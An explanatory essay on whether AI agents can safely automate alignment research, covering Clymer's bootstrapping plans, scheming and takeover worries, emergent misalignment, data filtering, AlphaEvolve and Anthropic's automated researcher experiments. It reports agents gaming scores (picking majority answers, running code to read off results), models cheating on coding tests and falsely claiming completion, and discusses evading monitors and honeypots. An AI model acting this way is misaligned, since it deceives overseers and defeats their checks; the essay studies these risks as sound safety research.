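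At each step, a weaker system has to supervise a stronger one. Clymer suggests that many one-year agents could together grade one two-year agent. They could also use historical data to train it on forecasting questions they couldn't have answered themselves, hiding the known answers from it.

Clymer contrasts this with his "god emperor test", which an AI passes if it would keep democratic institutions in power even when it could do whatever it liked. He thinks most people would fail, and that the first agents don't have to pass. He grants that they might be able to seize power. But to do so they would have to break their instructions on a project much like the ones they trained on, and he sees no good reason to be confident that they would.

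One commenter answered that an agent able to do a year of valuable research would probably be a general reasoner, and so could ask itself why it was doing the work. Another pointed out that Claude still cheated on one-hour programming tasks. Developers can automatically check whether a model has tampered with a program's tests, but they have no similar check for whether a change to an AI makes it more obedient or just better at evading oversight.

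Small losses could also add up. If alignment survives each step with probability *p*, and the steps are independent, the chance that it survives *n* steps is:

*P* = *p*^*n*

The commenter who raised this used 98% as an example value of *p*. Going from a one-year project to one of about a thousand years takes ten doublings, and 0.98 to the tenth power is about 0.82. If *p* is 90%, the chance falls to about 0.35.

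The formula assumes nobody repairs the damage. Clymer expects a varied population of agents to drift in different ways, so they could notice and correct one another's faults. This is plausible for faults that differ from agent to agent, but if the same training gave them all the same fault, they might all miss it.

Clymer considers it an open question whether the first capable agents will scheme. A researcher who had tested OpenAI's models for covert misbehaviour objected that current techniques reduce it but don't eliminate it, even in easy cases. Clymer replied that behaviour this rare isn't scheming in the classical sense, though he agreed it was dangerous. This distinction won't be very reassuring if rare covert behaviour becomes more frequent as projects get longer.

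### Training an assistant to seek the truth

Yudkowsky doubted that the chain could start. Commenting on an earlier post by Clymer, *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?*, he argued that training produces whatever the graders approve of. He imagined the charity Open Philanthropy trying in 2020 to train an AI to tell it honestly if its expectation of AGI in 2050 was groundless. If the charity's judges always gave the prize to essays saying that the risk was even smaller than the charity thought, the AI would learn to write such essays.

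In *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* (2025), Clymer proposes grading how an AI reaches its conclusions, which he calls "training for truth-seeking". Developers would give agents research questions and score the agents on how they respond to evidence and whether they identify the important uncertainties. They would also train the agents to report their findings as accurately as top human experts do. To limit bias, developers would choose questions on which graders have few preconceptions, such as how student loan policies affect university enrolment, and avoid ones like whether guns should be legal.

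Developers would train several agents in slightly different ways. Before an important decision, such as whether to release a model, the agents would do the equivalent of many months of human research and debate, then give a combined answer. To test the method, developers could withhold all data from after 2020 and see whether the agents predicted later events and rediscovered the main results in major fields.

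Clymer acknowledges three weaknesses. Good habits learned on easy questions might not carry over to hard ones, and graders' politics could influence how they judge even dull questions. His main worry is that an agent might appear to seek the truth only because it wants approval or power. The training does nothing to rule this out, so developers would need other research to do that.

Critics added that bad AI research can be very hard to tell from good research. Grading the reasoning doesn't avoid this problem, because a subtle mistake there can be as hard to spot as one in the conclusion. One commenter thought an agent would detect when it was answering a question that people could grade, unless developers withheld so much knowledge that it became a poor researcher. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* points out that truth is easy to define for training in mathematics, but that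 truth-seeking matters most in fields where truth isn't easy to define, such as philosophy and conceptual alignment research.

The test on withheld data is the best part of the proposal, because the answers already exist and don't depend on a grader's opinion. It would show that the agents can find correct answers, but it would be weaker evidence that they would report unwelcome ones when nobody could check.

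In the earlier exchange, Clymer also suggested training an AI to simulate a top researcher, such as Yudkowsky, working for three months. That simulation would create one that could work for six months, and so on. Yudkowsky didn't think anyone could train an actress to play him successfully "without her going dangerous", because a mind at that level starts to reflect on itself. Clymer said this wouldn't surprise him, and that preventing it was most of the problem people needed to solve.

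Another commenter asked what developers should do when they detect a scheming thought, since training against it may only teach the model to hide it. Clymer suggested training with one detection tool and using another to check whether the scheming was gone. The commenter replied that developers mostly wouldn't know whether they had removed the scheming or only the signal that revealed it. Clymer agreed that this trial and error requires paranoia, but still thought researchers could learn which training methods produce schemers.

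### Systems only just capable enough

In his replies to Rogero, Greenblatt concedes that AIs able to outperform top human experts at safety research would pose a serious threat, and that it would be hard to control them while getting useful work from them. If people deployed them widely without strong countermeasures and let industry keep expanding for several years, the AIs could probably take over the world without becoming any more capable. He also expects them to understand their own motives, often quite well. They would have to stay aligned even with that understanding, which he thinks is probably hard to achieve.

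It would be hard for people to align a wildly superhuman AI directly, but he thinks it may be much easier to align one that is only just capable enough to take over safety research. He also thinks it reasonably likely that such systems won't scheme by default, even without a major advance in how developers steer them.

Rogero replied that nobody knows how to engineer a chosen goal into a weak AI either. He thought thoroughly aligning a weak AI would take such deep understanding that most of it would also apply to superintelligence. However, by an aligned AI he meant one that steers entirely towards human values, whereas Greenblatt meant one that robustly pursues its developers' aims in practice as it does safety research and manages the situation, including on tasks nobody can easily check.

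Rogero's reply has less force against this lower standard. People often rely on colleagues whose values they only partly share, and Clymer similarly asks only for agents as earnest as human researchers. But one of Clymer's critics observed that people have long experience with how other people's goals change, and that the goals of AI systems could change in much stranger ways.

Greenblatt expects AIs too weak to rebel to help by adding labour, so that far more work goes into aligning the more capable systems that will take over safety work. He doesn't claim that the weaker AIs could take over all of it themselves. The added labour would help little if Rogero is right about partial alignment.

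How much labour they could add depends on the work. In the comments on Clymer's truth-seeking post, one participant guessed that cheap, fast agents that can do week-long machine-learning tasks but have no interesting ideas might speed up safety work five to ten times. By Amdahl's law, a fivefold speed-up requires handing over at least 80% of the work, and a tenfold one at least 90%. A critic doubted that such tasks make up this much of the work needed to understand intelligence deeply. He added that people often need to know the details of an experiment to learn from it, and learning those details takes up some of the time the agents save.

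### Limits while people establish trust

Carlsmith, Clymer and Greenblatt don't rely on narrow reasoning, but their plans still need other limits for a while. Clymer's first agents have narrow assignments, because people must be able to check their projects. Carlsmith wants developers to limit an AI's means by closing off dangerous options, such as copying itself out of the company's computers. Greenblatt argues for limiting capability by using systems that are only just good enough. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026) similarly says it is safest to hand over safety work and strategic decisions to AIs only slightly above the minimum capability the job requires.

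Limiting an assistant to a narrow subject would be harder. Carlsmith agrees that alignment research involves unusually dangerous topics, including human psychology, game theory and computer security. But frontier models already learn about these from internet text, so he thinks the additional risk of using them for alignment research is worth taking.

The limits let developers gather evidence about an assistant before it can do much harm, but they also make the evidence less informative. An assistant that behaves well on week-long tasks in a sealed-off computer has shown only how it behaves there, and an assistant hiding its real aims would have good reason to behave well there too. Whenever developers lengthen the tasks or open a new channel to the outside, they have to guess how the assistant will behave then.

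Clymer's small steps make each guess safer if good behaviour weakens gradually as conditions become less familiar. They offer much less protection against an AI that is waiting for an opportunity, because the next permission might provide it. Small steps can also fail without scheming, through the kind of undetected error that *Automated alignment is harder than you think* examines.

Establishing trust this way takes time, and developers would have little time if AI were rapidly improving itself. Carlsmith thinks rushing through a lot of automated alignment research in those conditions would be extremely dangerous, even with an assistant people had good reason to trust.

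## Whether research skills can be separated inside a model

Clymer and Greenblatt want developers to establish trust in a general assistant. Trust would matter less if developers could build an assistant that was good at research but bad at planning against people. That would require the two abilities to be separate enough inside a model for training to produce one without the other. Ngo and Yudkowsky debated this mostly through analogies to cars and to eyes and ears. Researchers have since tested related questions, such as whether training a model on mathematics also improves its planning, and whether a model can be made to forget one subject while keeping the rest.

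### One factor behind many test scores

Models that score well on one benchmark, a standard set of test questions or tasks, usually score well on others. Epoch AI compared how more than a dozen benchmarks rank the same models. The median correlation between pairs of rankings was 0.73, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. It was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same kind, such as two coding tests, and still 0.68 for benchmarks of different kinds.

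Principal component analysis measures how much of such a pattern can be summarized by a single number per model. It starts with a table of scores that has one row for each model and one column for each benchmark. It gives each benchmark a weight and adds up each model's weighted scores, choosing the weights so that the totals differ as much as possible between models. These totals are the first principal component. The second is another set of weighted totals, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for as much of the remaining variation as possible. If the first component explains most of the variance (the overall spread in the scores), one number per model is enough to roughly predict most of that model's results.

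In a simple case, there are *K* benchmarks, all rescaled to have the same spread, and every pair has the same positive correlation *r*. The first component then explains this share of the variance:

(1 + (*K* − 1)*r*) / *K*

If every pair of five benchmarks had a correlation of 0.75, the first principal component would explain 80% of the variance in scores. It would still explain 20% if the benchmarks were unrelated, so a large share means less when there are few benchmarks.

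Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto analysed the scores of 77 base models, which have learned only to predict text, on tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024). The first principal component of the scores explained nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three together explained about 97%. They also used weaker models' results on ordinary tests to predict accurately how well GPT-4 would do on agent tasks, and programming ability contributed most to the prediction. In these models, coding ability and performance on agent tasks rose together.

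Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* covers newer and harder benchmarks, and the first component explains only about half of the variance in scores. All its weights are positive, so it works like an average of all the benchmarks. The second component is barely distinguishable from noise. Models score high on it if they are good at operating computers and poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, hence the name "Claudiness".

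If a single ability governed performance on every task, we would expect a strong common factor. But Epoch AI points out that the scores would look much the same if the abilities were unrelated and developers improved them all at once because customers want models that can do everything. Newer cars tend to have both better brakes and better stereos, yet a mechanic can remove the stereo without affecting the brakes. Claudiness is slight evidence that the abilities of AI models are similarly separable, since Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a result.

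Models also differ from the people whose test scores psychologists analyse. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, notes that developers design each model to beat the last one, train on overlapping text from the internet, and aim at benchmarks they already know. All of this raises the correlations between benchmark scores, even without a shared mechanism. A wide range of release dates raises them too. Epoch AI has time horizons for models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any benchmark would rank models that far apart in the same order.

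The common factor may also be weakening. On four benchmarks, Krakauer found that it explained 92% of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024. It explained 64% among models released after September 2024, when companies began to train models to reason at length. The later group has only four models, too few to confirm a change statistically. If the change is real, the new division seems to be between searching deeply for an answer and recalling a wide range of facts. That would do little to help someone who wants an assistant with narrow reasoning, because it separates reasoning from knowledge rather than research from planning.

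These benchmarks mostly test knowledge, mathematics, coding and computer use. None that weighs heavily in the results measures how well a model can predict or mislead the people who oversee it. So the analyses can't show whether that ability rises with the others, let alone that it has to.

### Training on mathematics alone

A more direct test is to train a model in one field and see what else changes. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, did this with Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model with 14 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers). They trained it only on mathematics problems and compared two training methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce worked solutions, which in this study came from a larger model and reached the right answer. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own solutions and is rewarded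 when the final answer is correct.

The table gives some of the scores, in per cent, before and after training.

| Test | Before training | After reinforcement learning | After supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
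| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |
| CoQA (questions in a conversation) | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 |

Both methods made the model much better at mathematics. After reinforcement learning it was also better at everything else in the table, though only slightly at following instructions. After supervised fine-tuning it was better at science and planning but worse at programming, conversation and following instructions.

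Huan and colleagues designed this experiment to check a similar difference they had found in an audit of more than twenty open reasoning models. Most models that did well in mathematics failed to carry their gains over to other fields, but those trained by reinforcement learning transferred their gains more consistently, whatever their size or design. A possible reason is that reinforcement learning changes a model less. In the experiment with Qwen3, the model's internal activity on mathematics problems shifted less than half as far under reinforcement learning as under supervised fine-tuning.

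The planning scores matter most for narrow assistance. They rose about sixfold under both methods, although the training problems were all mathematics. Part of this rise may be superficial, because base models often fail to give answers in the form a test requires, and any training on questions and answers helps with that. The test also consists of planning puzzles described in words, which don't involve predicting a reviewer. Even so, a developer who wanted to improve only a model's mathematics would have improved its planning too. OpenAI might find the same if it made its models better at mathematics specifically, an option Pachocki has mentioned.

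Supervised fine-tuning made the model narrower, but in an unhelpful way. The model lost much of its ability to follow instructions, which people rely on to direct an assistant, and its planning score went up.

### Insecure code and unrelated behaviour

Training a model in one field can change how it behaves as well as what it can do. The best-known case is an experiment by Betley and colleagues, who fine-tuned models on answers containing code with security vulnerabilities. According to the summary in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models then wrote insecure code and also gave toxic and otherwise troubling answers to general questions. This effect, called emergent misalignment, was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model specialised in programming.

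The effect did not appear when the models trained on secure code, or on insecure code presented as teaching material. The teaching code was just as bad, so learning to write insecure code was not enough to change a model's behaviour elsewhere. The effect seems to depend on what the code implies about its author, since only a careless or malicious programmer would give insecure code to someone who hadn't asked for it.

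On this account, a model learns from its original training text to imitate many kinds of people, or personas, and fine-tuning strengthens an unpleasant one. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) takes up this idea, and *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) tests it on the open model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Harmful training in four unrelated fields involved the same small set of patterns in the model's internal activity, which were present before any fine-tuning. Blocking these patterns throughout fine-tuning cut the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to a model that had received no harmful training raised the rate to as much as 45.4%.

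Other work supports the general picture. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports that strengthening a single internal feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62% across four open models. Similar adjustments brought misaligned models most of the way back to normal. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) finds that narrow fine-tuning shifts a model's internal activity in similar directions for the training questions and unrelated ones.

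The effect is less common than the first reports suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only two of twelve open models with 8 billion to 671 billion parameters. Larger models were more susceptible, which is a bad sign for frontier systems. Stopping training early removed the effect and kept 93% of the task improvement on average. In a further test with medical data, however, early stopping prevented the model from becoming untruthful in general in only 67% of cases.

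Given these results, developers who train an assistant for one job can't assume that the rest of its behaviour will stay the same. But blocking a few internal patterns or stopping training in time prevented most of the damage, so a bad disposition can to some extent be separated from the skill that came with it. A model that keeps its good disposition also keeps whatever ability it has to plan, so these methods are more useful for making a general assistant trustworthy than for building a narrow one.

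### Skills that need broad training

A developer could try to avoid these side effects by never training a general model. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) studied when this is possible, using an artificial task in which they controlled how the skills depended on one another.

The task uses parity, which is whether a group of zeros and ones contains an odd or an even number of ones. Each example has 64 such digits and four switches, and each switch belongs to its own group of four digits. If one switch is on, the correct answer is the parity of its group. If all four are on, the answer is the parity of all sixteen digits together. Writing *p*₁ to *p*₄ for the parities of the four groups, with 1 for odd and 0 for even, the answer to the hard problem is:

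*p* = *p*₁ ⊕ *p*₂ ⊕ *p*₃ ⊕ *p*₄

The symbol ⊕ stands for addition in which 1 + 1 = 0. A network that has already learned the four easy problems therefore only has to combine their answers.

Michaud and colleagues trained forty small networks on the hard problem alone, and none had learned it after two billion examples. When they trained another forty on a mixture of easy and hard problems, 27 learned the hard problem within the same number of examples, even though it made up only a fifth of their training.

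Michaud and colleagues call the task fairly contrived and point out that developers can train a self-driving car without a huge collection of text. The breadth that helped was also quite limited, because the four easy problems are parts of the hard one. A developer could in principle identify the simpler skills research depends on and train a model only on those. But if planning an experiment is one of those skills, the model would still learn to plan.

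The alternative is to train a broad model first and then cut it down. Pruning removes the neurons or other parts of a network that contribute least to the skill the developer wants to keep. Michaud and colleagues pruned a network that had learned two unrelated families of parity problems. Keeping one family often left traces of the other, and a little retraining partly brought it back. The two were more entangled in some networks than in others, depending on the random numbers each network started from. Some extra training on the wanted problems, with a penalty that pushes a network to use fewer neurons, separated them cleanly. After that, none of the retraining the researchers tried restored the other family.

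Michaud and colleagues' results for language models are less clear. They pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model from Meta, to specialise it in predicting Python code, and then retrained it briefly. Reaching a given performance at a given size took much less data this way than training a small model from scratch or training one to imitate a larger model. However, after a moderate amount of retraining, removing parts at random worked about as well as removing the parts that mattered least for Python, so the skill did not seem to sit in any particular set of neurons that pruning could spare. They also didn't test what the pruned models could still do outside Python, so nobody knows whether pruning made the models narrower as well as smaller.

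They end with two possible explanations for a model's generality. The model might have learned a large collection of circuits for particular tasks, in which case developers should be able to copy out the ones they need. Or its ability might come from "a single unified algorithm", in which case a narrow system as strong as a general one could be hard to make. These are close to Epoch AI's two explanations of the common factor, and the pruning results do not show which is correct either.

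### Removing a subject from the training data

Separation has worked most clearly when knowledge was removed before a model learned it. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out biology text that could help someone make a weapon, then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. Their software first flagged documents containing at least two words from a list that included "pathogen". In one version, they then used a trained classifier to select which flagged documents to keep in the last stage of training. A stricter version removed every flagged document, about 8% of the total in the main stage.

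The filtered models did no better than chance on a test that showed them one possible answer at a time. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss in unrelated abilities. They then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text over 10,000 steps. The models still resisted relearning it, whereas earlier safeguards, which developers add after a model has learned the material, tend to fail within a few hundred steps.

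Filtering whole documents from training data discards a lot of harmless text along with a few dangerous sentences. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered single tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to remove it while keeping biology, in models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. A classifier marked the medical tokens. Training then ignored the model's predictions of those tokens and, in one version, also hid the tokens from the model.

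Rathi and Radford measured the effect of filtering by estimating how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as a filtered one. When they hid medical tokens, the unfiltered model needed about one seven-thousandth of the computation used to train their largest filtered model, compared with about one thirtieth when they removed whole documents. The largest filtered models scored near chance on two medical examinations, did slightly worse in biology, and matched unfiltered models in other subjects. Filtering was more effective in larger models. Hiding the tokens also made it easier to train a model to refuse medical questions.

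Developers can therefore make a language model much narrower in subject, at least at the sizes tested. Both experiments used models far smaller than current frontier systems, and Rathi and Radford warn that a much larger model might learn a subject from the few examples that get past the filter.

### Why planning is harder to filter than medicine

Success in removing medical knowledge is weak evidence that developers could remove the ability to plan. Medical facts come from a limited body of text that a classifier can recognise, but planning appears in recipes, novels, match reports, business emails, proofs and almost any discussion of what to do next. No list of words would find it all, and a filter strict enough to remove most of it would leave little to train on. Even that filter might not work, because Huan and colleagues' model became better at planning puzzles by practising mathematics.

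Rathi and Radford similarly distinguish tokens that make a model more capable of something dangerous from tokens that are about a subject. An ideal filter would remove exactly the first set, but theirs removes the second. The two sets overlap a great deal for medicine but may hardly overlap for planning, since a model could learn more about planning from a thousand detective stories than from a textbook on it.

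Some evidence also comes from attempts to filter out something other than knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues compared their results with those of two other teams that had removed toxic and harmful text from training data. The models trained on the filtered data were sometimes easier to trick into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which a model can learn only from a small number of documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity, which need no precise knowledge. Planning is an ability rather than a tendency, but like toxicity it doesn't depend on a particular set of facts, so filtering may not work for it either.

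A model can also still use removed facts when someone supplies them. O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models questions and a passage containing the answers, and the models did well. A safeguard added after training stopped the models from using the passage, but it failed when an attacker both supplied the passage and fine-tuned the model. This weakness matters a great deal for a research assistant because much of its work is reading. If developers removed everything about how companies monitor AI systems, the assistant could still learn about it from a paper that somebody asked it to summarise.

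Filtering might still make a model worse at planning against its overseers by removing knowledge it would need, even if its general ability to plan stayed intact. Rathi and Radford suggest leaving out text about how people monitor a model's written reasoning and about honeypots, which are tests that tempt a model to misbehave while researchers watch. They expect their results to extend to such material but haven't tested this.

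This would suit an assistant that writes code for protein-folding experiments. It suits alignment research much less, because alignment researchers study honeypots and monitoring, and an assistant has to understand them to improve them. The knowledge developers would most like to remove is therefore also knowledge the assistant needs.

### A general model with an automatic scorer

Working systems show what developers choose to build, which is weaker evidence about what they could build. AlphaFold, which pessimists and their critics both discuss, is a specialised model, and nobody has to limit its assignments to keep it from doing anything except biology. Google DeepMind built its later system AlphaEvolve, which discovers algorithms and mathematical constructions, around general language models. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) and *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize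 Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describe how it works:

1. A person describes the problem and supplies a simple starting program and an evaluator, which is a program that scores solutions.
2. The harness selects some of the better programs found so far and puts them into prompts.
3. The language models propose changes to these programs.
4. The harness runs the new programs, and the evaluator scores them.
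5. The harness keeps the best correct programs, along with enough variety that the search does not settle on one approach too early, and returns to the second step.

For example, someone might want to fit as many equal circles as possible into a square. The evaluator would count the circles and check that none overlap. The language model never has to decide what counts as a good arrangement or whether the problem is worth studying.

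AlphaEvolve's task is narrow, because each run has one problem with a fixed score. Its means are also fairly narrow, since its language models can only propose code for the harness to run. But its reasoning is as general as that of those models. According to the survey *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025), people have used it to schedule work in data centres, design circuits and improve code for multiplying matrices. They could switch between such different problems by changing the description, the starting program and the evaluator.

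People still do much of the thinking. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of mathematical work with AlphaEvolve, reports that experts spent many months discovering constraints they had not stated and adjusting the evaluator's scoring until the system produced valid solutions. Much of the judgement in the project went into the evaluator.

The harness does not depend on one company's model. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes a similar open system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks and performed well for its cost with openly available models. Those models are also general language models, so the result doesn't show that a narrow model would be enough. Researchers could test that by running a filtered or pruned model in the same harness and comparing the scores. If it did as well as a general model, developers could have an assistant for this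 work that was narrow in subject as well as in assignment and means.

AlphaEvolve, for example, gets new results from a general reasoner while giving it only narrow tasks. Its safety comes from the harness and the evaluator, so developers lose it if they move the same language model into a harness with fewer limits. The approach also works only on problems whose solutions a program can score, which rules out what Carlsmith calls conceptual research.

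## Whether research work can be divided into parts that need no judgement

AlphaEvolve's users made most of the judgements themselves by choosing the problem and writing the evaluator. If alignment research could be divided the same way, people could give an assistant only the parts that need no judgement. Its assignment could then be narrow even if its reasoning was general. Whether this is possible depends on how much judgement a task still needs after someone has specified it.

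### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Aleksandr Bowkis, Marie Buhl, Jacob Pfau and Geoffrey Irving of the UK government's AI Security Institute doubt that research can be divided cleanly into parts that need judgement and parts that don't. They use Jan Leike's distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, has clear criteria of success, so people can verify the result and experts reliably agree about it. A fuzzy task, such as deciding what a research paper implies, lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about whether someone has done it well.

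Some fuzzy tasks are easy to check. Anyone can see whether a picture contains a bus, although it is hard to write a rule for recognising one. Bowkis and colleagues worry about fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise because people systematically misjudge the results. Their historical example is the aether, an invisible medium that most nineteenth-century physicists believed carried light, despite a lack of evidence. Physicists gave it up only after the experiments of Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905.

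Carlsmith classifies whole research questions as empirical or conceptual, but a single experiment can include both crisp and fuzzy tasks. Alignment research has many fuzzy tasks because researchers can't directly observe what they care about. Nobody can safely put an AI in a position to do serious harm and wait to see whether it does. Researchers instead test its honesty, examine its internal activity, or study models they have trained to misbehave, and then judge how much the results reveal. They must also combine this evidence to estimate how likely the next model is to be scheming.

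In the early stages of automation, people would set the targets and weigh the evidence while agents ran the experiments. Bowkis and colleagues point out that the agents' tasks are fuzzy too, although they appear crisp. For example, an agent that looks for ways to make a model misbehave has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test, how to interpret what the model did, and how to present the results.

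### The choices inside one instruction

Suppose a team tells an assistant to test whether a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, detects when the model is lying. The answer will be a percentage, which makes the instruction sound complete, but the assistant has to make several choices before it can report one.

| Choice | What the assistant has to settle | Crisp or fuzzy |
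|---|---|---|
| Which lies | Whether to use false statements the model makes on request, lies it tells under pressure, or lies that hide a plan of its own | Fuzzy and hard to supervise |
| What the model knew | How to tell a lie from an honest mistake | Fuzzy |
| Which data | How far the test questions should differ from those used to train the probe | Fuzzy, though checking for duplicates is crisp |
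| Code | How to record the model's activity and train the probe | Crisp |
| Which layer | Which stage of the model's processing the probe should read | Crisp, if the rule is to take the best score on spare data |
| Which baseline | Whether to compare the probe with guessing, or with a program that reads only the model's answers | Fuzzy |
| Score | What share of lies the probe catches at a given rate of false alarms | Crisp, once somebody has chosen the rate |
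| An odd result | Whether a failure on arithmetic questions is a bug, an exception or the main finding | Fuzzy and hard to supervise |
| Conclusion | Whether to expect the same result in stronger models | Fuzzy and hard to supervise |

The choice of baseline alone could decide whether the probe appears to work. If the probe catches 90% of lies, it easily beats guessing. But if a program that reads only the model's answers catches 88%, the probe may be detecting little more than the wording, and might miss a lie worded like the truth. An assistant that compared the probe only with guessing would report a success, even if all its code were correct.

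The team could define the task more precisely by choosing the lies, the data and the baseline in advance. It would then be doing much of the research itself, which is fine if the aim is to save time on programming. But it still could not decide in advance how to handle an odd result, because it would not know what the result would be.

The chance that an assistant gets every choice right follows the same formula as the chance that alignment survives every step of Clymer's plan. If the assistant gets each choice right 95% of the time, errors are independent and nobody reviews the choices, it has an 86% chance of getting three choices right but only a 0.6% chance of getting a hundred right. To have an 86% chance with a hundred choices, it would have to get each one right about 99.85% of the time. At 95% accuracy, a reviewer who found and corrected nine errors in ten would raise the chance for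 a hundred choices from 0.6% to about 61%.

These numbers are only illustrative. The formula counts a project as a failure if any choice is wrong, although many choices hardly affect the conclusion and researchers often discover mistakes later. It also treats errors as independent, which they rarely are. An assistant that misunderstands what lying is will probably choose the wrong lies, the wrong data and the wrong baseline together. When errors cluster like this, more projects are entirely correct than the formula predicts. Clustered errors may also be harder to notice, because the bad choices are consistent with one another.

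### Why errors could pass review

Bowkis and colleagues expect undetected errors even from agents that are not scheming. If people train an agent by rewarding research they approve of, the agent learns to produce research that looks right to them. Where their judgement is flawed, the remaining errors will tend to be ones they don't notice. Agents also make mistakes that people would not think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which might reveal the test's purpose to the model they are testing.

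In most fields, later work corrects such errors, as it did with the aether. Alignment researchers may not get the chance, because an overconfident safety assessment could lead a company to release a misaligned AI before anybody finds the mistake.

Research can also mislead even when every part is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give some evidence that the next model is not scheming, but all rely on the same theory of how models behave. Suppose each paper's test would miss a schemer 30% of the time. If the tests were independent, all ten would miss it about six times in a million. If every miss came from a fault in the shared theory, all ten would miss it 30% of the time. Agents that share their training are especially likely to produce research with shared faults.

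Several plans for supervising AI divide its work into small subtasks, have people judge each one, and then combine the answers into a judgement of the whole. Bowkis and colleagues object that some subtasks will still be fuzzy, such as deciding how relevant one experiment is to the next model. They also think existing methods lack a good way to combine uncertain answers that depend on one another. Dividing the work could still help if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but they consider it an open question how often that is true in alignment research.

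They have better evidence that agents make errors than that the errors will escape notice. They cite company tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished 29% of the time. But they concede that many current errors are relatively easy to catch.

### Research with a fixed score

Agents can do very well when people have already made most of the fuzzy decisions. In the experiment described in Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on how a weak model can train a stronger one. The weak model stands in for people, and the strong one for an AI smarter than they are. Anthropic measured success by how much of the gap between the two the training recovered:

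gap recovered = (*S* − *W*) / (*C* − *W*)

Here *W* is the weak teacher's score, *S* is the strong model's score after learning from that teacher, and *C* is the score it could reach by learning from correct answers. The result is 0 if the strong model does no better than its teacher and 1 if its score reaches *C*.

People chose the problem, the two models, the data and the score, and gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools. The agents proposed the ideas, designed and ran the experiments, analysed the results, and shared their findings on a forum. Two Anthropic researchers had already spent seven days on four promising methods from earlier research and recovered 23% of the gap. After five more days and a combined 800 hours of work, the agents recovered 97%, at a cost of about $18,000.

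The agents made many choices for themselves, and this seems to have helped them. Left alone, they designed small experiments to test an idea before committing to larger ones. When Anthropic prescribed a fixed sequence of ideas, plan, then code, the agents made much less progress. So dividing research into very small assignments may make an assistant less useful, even when the aim is clear.

Agents can also game a clear aim. One agent noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct, so it told the strong model to pick that answer and ignored the teacher. Another ran the code it was supposed to assess and read off the result. Anthropic found and disqualified these entries, but judging by score alone would have rewarded them.

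The score also couldn't show how well a method would work in other settings. The agents' best method recovered 94% of the gap on new mathematics tasks and 47% on coding tasks, but it gave no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system. That trial tested only one idea and used simple scoring, so it is weak evidence that the agents' methods fail on larger models. Anthropic says it chose the problem because it was unusually well suited to automation, and that most alignment problems are much less neat.

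In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner broadened the approach to ten faults that researchers could already measure with public benchmarks. For each fault, the agents tried to improve scores on three to five benchmarks at once. The program calculated what share of the possible improvement a method achieved on each benchmark, then took the geometric mean of those shares. A method that achieved 80% of the possible improvement on two benchmarks and none on a third would score zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 53%. The agents never saw the test questions, and the researchers kept one further benchmark secret. They also rejected any method that significantly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

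People needed a lot of judgement to design this system, but they could exercise it once, in advance, and have a program apply it to hundreds of methods. The design affected whether the agents' improvements generalised. They didn't when agents worked on a single benchmark, but when agents worked on the full set, the top method for every fault improved the model's score on the secret benchmark.

On average, the agents took 6.4 hours to beat the best of the 28 researchers' one-shot ideas, though the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Another test by Chen and colleagues better shows who needs to supply the judgement. They gave 30 runs a researcher's idea to start from and let 30 others choose their own direction, and the two groups did about equally well. The agents in both groups had read the same published research, so they still depended on human ideas. But an extra idea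 from an expert made little difference once they had that research and a good score.

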